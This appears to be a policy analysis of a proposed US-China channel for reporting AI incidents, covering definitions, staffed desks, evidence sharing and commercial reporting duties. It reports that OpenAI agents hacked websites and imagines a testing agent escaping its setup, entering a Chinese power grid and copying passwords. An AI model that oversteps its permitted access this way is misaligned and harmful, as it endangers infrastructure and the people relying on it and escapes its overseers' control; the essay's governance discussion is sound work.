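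Hacking by AI agents shows why the two governments need to talk. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. He couldn't see how one government would assure the other that no attack was under way.

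Suppose an American company is testing an agent that looks for software flaws. A mistake in the setup gives the agent access to the internet, and it enters the control network of a power company in Guangdong. It copies some passwords and keeps exploring, but doesn't switch anything off. Engineers at the power company trace the connection to an American cloud provider. To them, this looks like a foreign intelligence service preparing to cut the power.

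Whether this is an incident depends on the definition. If the channel covers only events that cause damage, nobody has to report anything until there is harm such as a power outage. The American proposal to cover threats to national security would leave the first judgment to the US government, which would have a strong reason to decide that a few copied passwords posed no threat, because it would otherwise have to report an embarrassing American mistake.

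A factual trigger would work better. Each government could promise to report whenever an AI system operated by one of its companies acts without permission inside certain kinds of system in the other country, such as power grids, hospitals and banks. This would produce some unnecessary alerts, but they would do far less harm than missed ones.

The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian argues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides should first agree on how to classify AI risks, what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. These definitions would be a sensible foundation for detailed rules, but agreeing on them could take years. The governments don't need to classify every other risk before agreeing that an AI agent inside a power grid warrants a phone call between them.

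Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but neither can be available at all hours to answer a call from the other country. Each country needs a desk staffed day and night by people who speak the other's language and can quickly reach both the companies and the agencies that defend computer networks. When the agent enters the grid, it is early afternoon in Washington, so the American desk would be fully staffed. If a Chinese agent entered a hospital's network in Ohio, it might be the middle of the night in Beijing.

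The desk would also need a link to the armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. A separate arrangement makes sense for ships and aircraft, but an American explanation sent to a civilian desk may reach Chinese generals too late if they are watching a different line.

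The first message should be sent quickly, before anyone has finished investigating. Officials might say only that the agent seems to belong to an American company, that as far as they know nobody in the government ordered the intrusion, and that the company is shutting the agent down. A proper report could follow within days. Early messages will sometimes be wrong, so both sides would need to accept corrections without treating them as proof of lying.

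But Washington can report only the incidents it knows about. If the company notices an incident and spends two days consulting its lawyers, even a perfect hotline will go unused for those two days. Each country would therefore need a domestic rule requiring its companies to tell the government within hours. The incident channel looks purely diplomatic, but it would require this piece of commercial regulation. The duty to report is a small obligation, though both countries would be imposing it on their own companies as part of a joint arrangement.

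Sharing evidence is the part of cooperation that could reveal too much, but it doesn't have to. The American company could hand over the times of the agent's actions, the internet addresses it used and a list of the commands it sent. The power company has its own records. If both show the same command at 2.14, the American list is probably genuine. The Chinese engineers could also check that the activity stops when the American company says it has shut the agent down. None of this would require the American company to share the model's weights or its training methods.

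However, the list of commands would show how the agent got in. The power company needs to know that to fix the security flaw, but American power stations may have the same flaw, and Washington might want a few days to fix it there first. An agreed delay in sharing how the agent got in seems reasonable, as long as it doesn't hold up the rest of the warning.

Matching records show what the agent did but not why. An intelligence service could deliberately send a commercial agent into the grid and call it an accident if anyone noticed. The best evidence that the intrusion was accidental is probably an alert that arrives before the victim has found the agent, followed by useful help in removing it. An intelligence service could fake this too, but it would have little to gain from revealing its own operation so early.

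Yuyuan Tantian also wants some consequence for a government that fails to report. A workable one is hard to identify, since neither country will let the other fine it. The two countries might do more good by agreeing that an alert is not an admission of hostile intent or legal liability. Without that agreement, lawyers for both the company and the government would advise against sending an alert.

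The channel would help much less with open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country ran a copy of Kimi K3 on a rented server and attacked an American hospital, Moonshot wouldn't know, and Beijing would have nothing to report even if Washington used the channel to ask. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models are behind any AI-based attack one sees. He offered no figures, but if he is even roughly right, the attacks that worry Washington most are mainly ones Beijing could tell it very little about.

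### How ambitious the talks should be

Before the Beijing summit, Mark MacCarthy and his co-author Carl Schonander called for a technical exchange that left out export controls. The September agreements suggest that this modest approach works. But an exchange doesn't oblige anyone to act. Both delegations could learn about an excellent test, and companies in their countries might still not use it.

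Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants negotiated constraints instead. These could change what companies do, which a seminar can't guarantee. They would also bring back Sacks's objection about verification, at least for anything not yet on the market, and Beijing's complaint about the chip controls.

Others would limit the talks to loss of human control. This is politically attractive because both presidents say they want humans to stay in charge, and neither gains from an agent that humans can't control. But it would leave out terrorists and criminals, who were Bessent's reason for starting the talks in May. The limit would also be hard to apply. In the power-grid example, the engineers wouldn't know for the first few hours whether the intruder was a runaway agent, a criminal or a spy, so a channel only for loss-of-control alerts would be hardest to use during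 that time.

Yuyuan Tantian would go further than any of these and place the AI talks within broader exchanges that give more countries a voice. It also quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thinks his state could build trust and institutions first if the federal government is slow. California is home to many of the companies concerned, but it can't represent the United States, and the incident channel in particular needs people with access to national intelligence.

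In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. This subject would bring the dialogue closest to a commercial control framework. It follows fairly naturally from the exchange Bessent described, because officials who have compared their tests will sooner or later ask whether companies have to pass them. Requiring companies to pass tests would still be a large step beyond comparing them, particularly for an administration whose own review is voluntary.

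Requiring companies to report serious incidents looks like the best first constraint. The channel can't work well without this requirement, it doesn't slow anyone's research, and a government that ignored it would mostly lose information about its own companies.

### Commercial rules, shared technology and "globalist regulation"

The September texts don't cover rules for selling AI. They don't require a safety test or commit either country to recognising the other's approvals, and they don't mention products that contain AI or include any offer of technology. The exchange of testing practices would involve sharing safety methods, but it appears in Bessent's speech, not in the agreed wording.

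The two governments do bargain over some export controls, but in the trade talks and without any link to AI safety. The same Chinese list includes an extension of the trade arrangements they reached in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. According to China Daily, these include the suspension of an American rule that applied export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

Trump has bluntly opposed sharing anything more valuable. After the September summit he said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

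VOA reports that he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's risks during the same visit.

Trump's hostility to regulation at the summit is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm on Fox News for "reasonable regulations" made with Xi. He may have adjusted his message for each audience. A more charitable reading is that he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar distinction in September, when he supported dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

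On that reading, a commercial framework between two countries might be acceptable in principle, since each government could write the common rules into its own law and no global body would enforce them. But Trump gave Fox a second condition, that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Companies could claim that almost any compulsory test would do this if it delayed a popular model. Xi was no more precise when he called for coordination, because he didn't say whether China would accept limits on its own companies.

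Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. The United States has asked the group not to govern AI, so any further agreement on AI between the two presidents will probably have to come from their own meeting.
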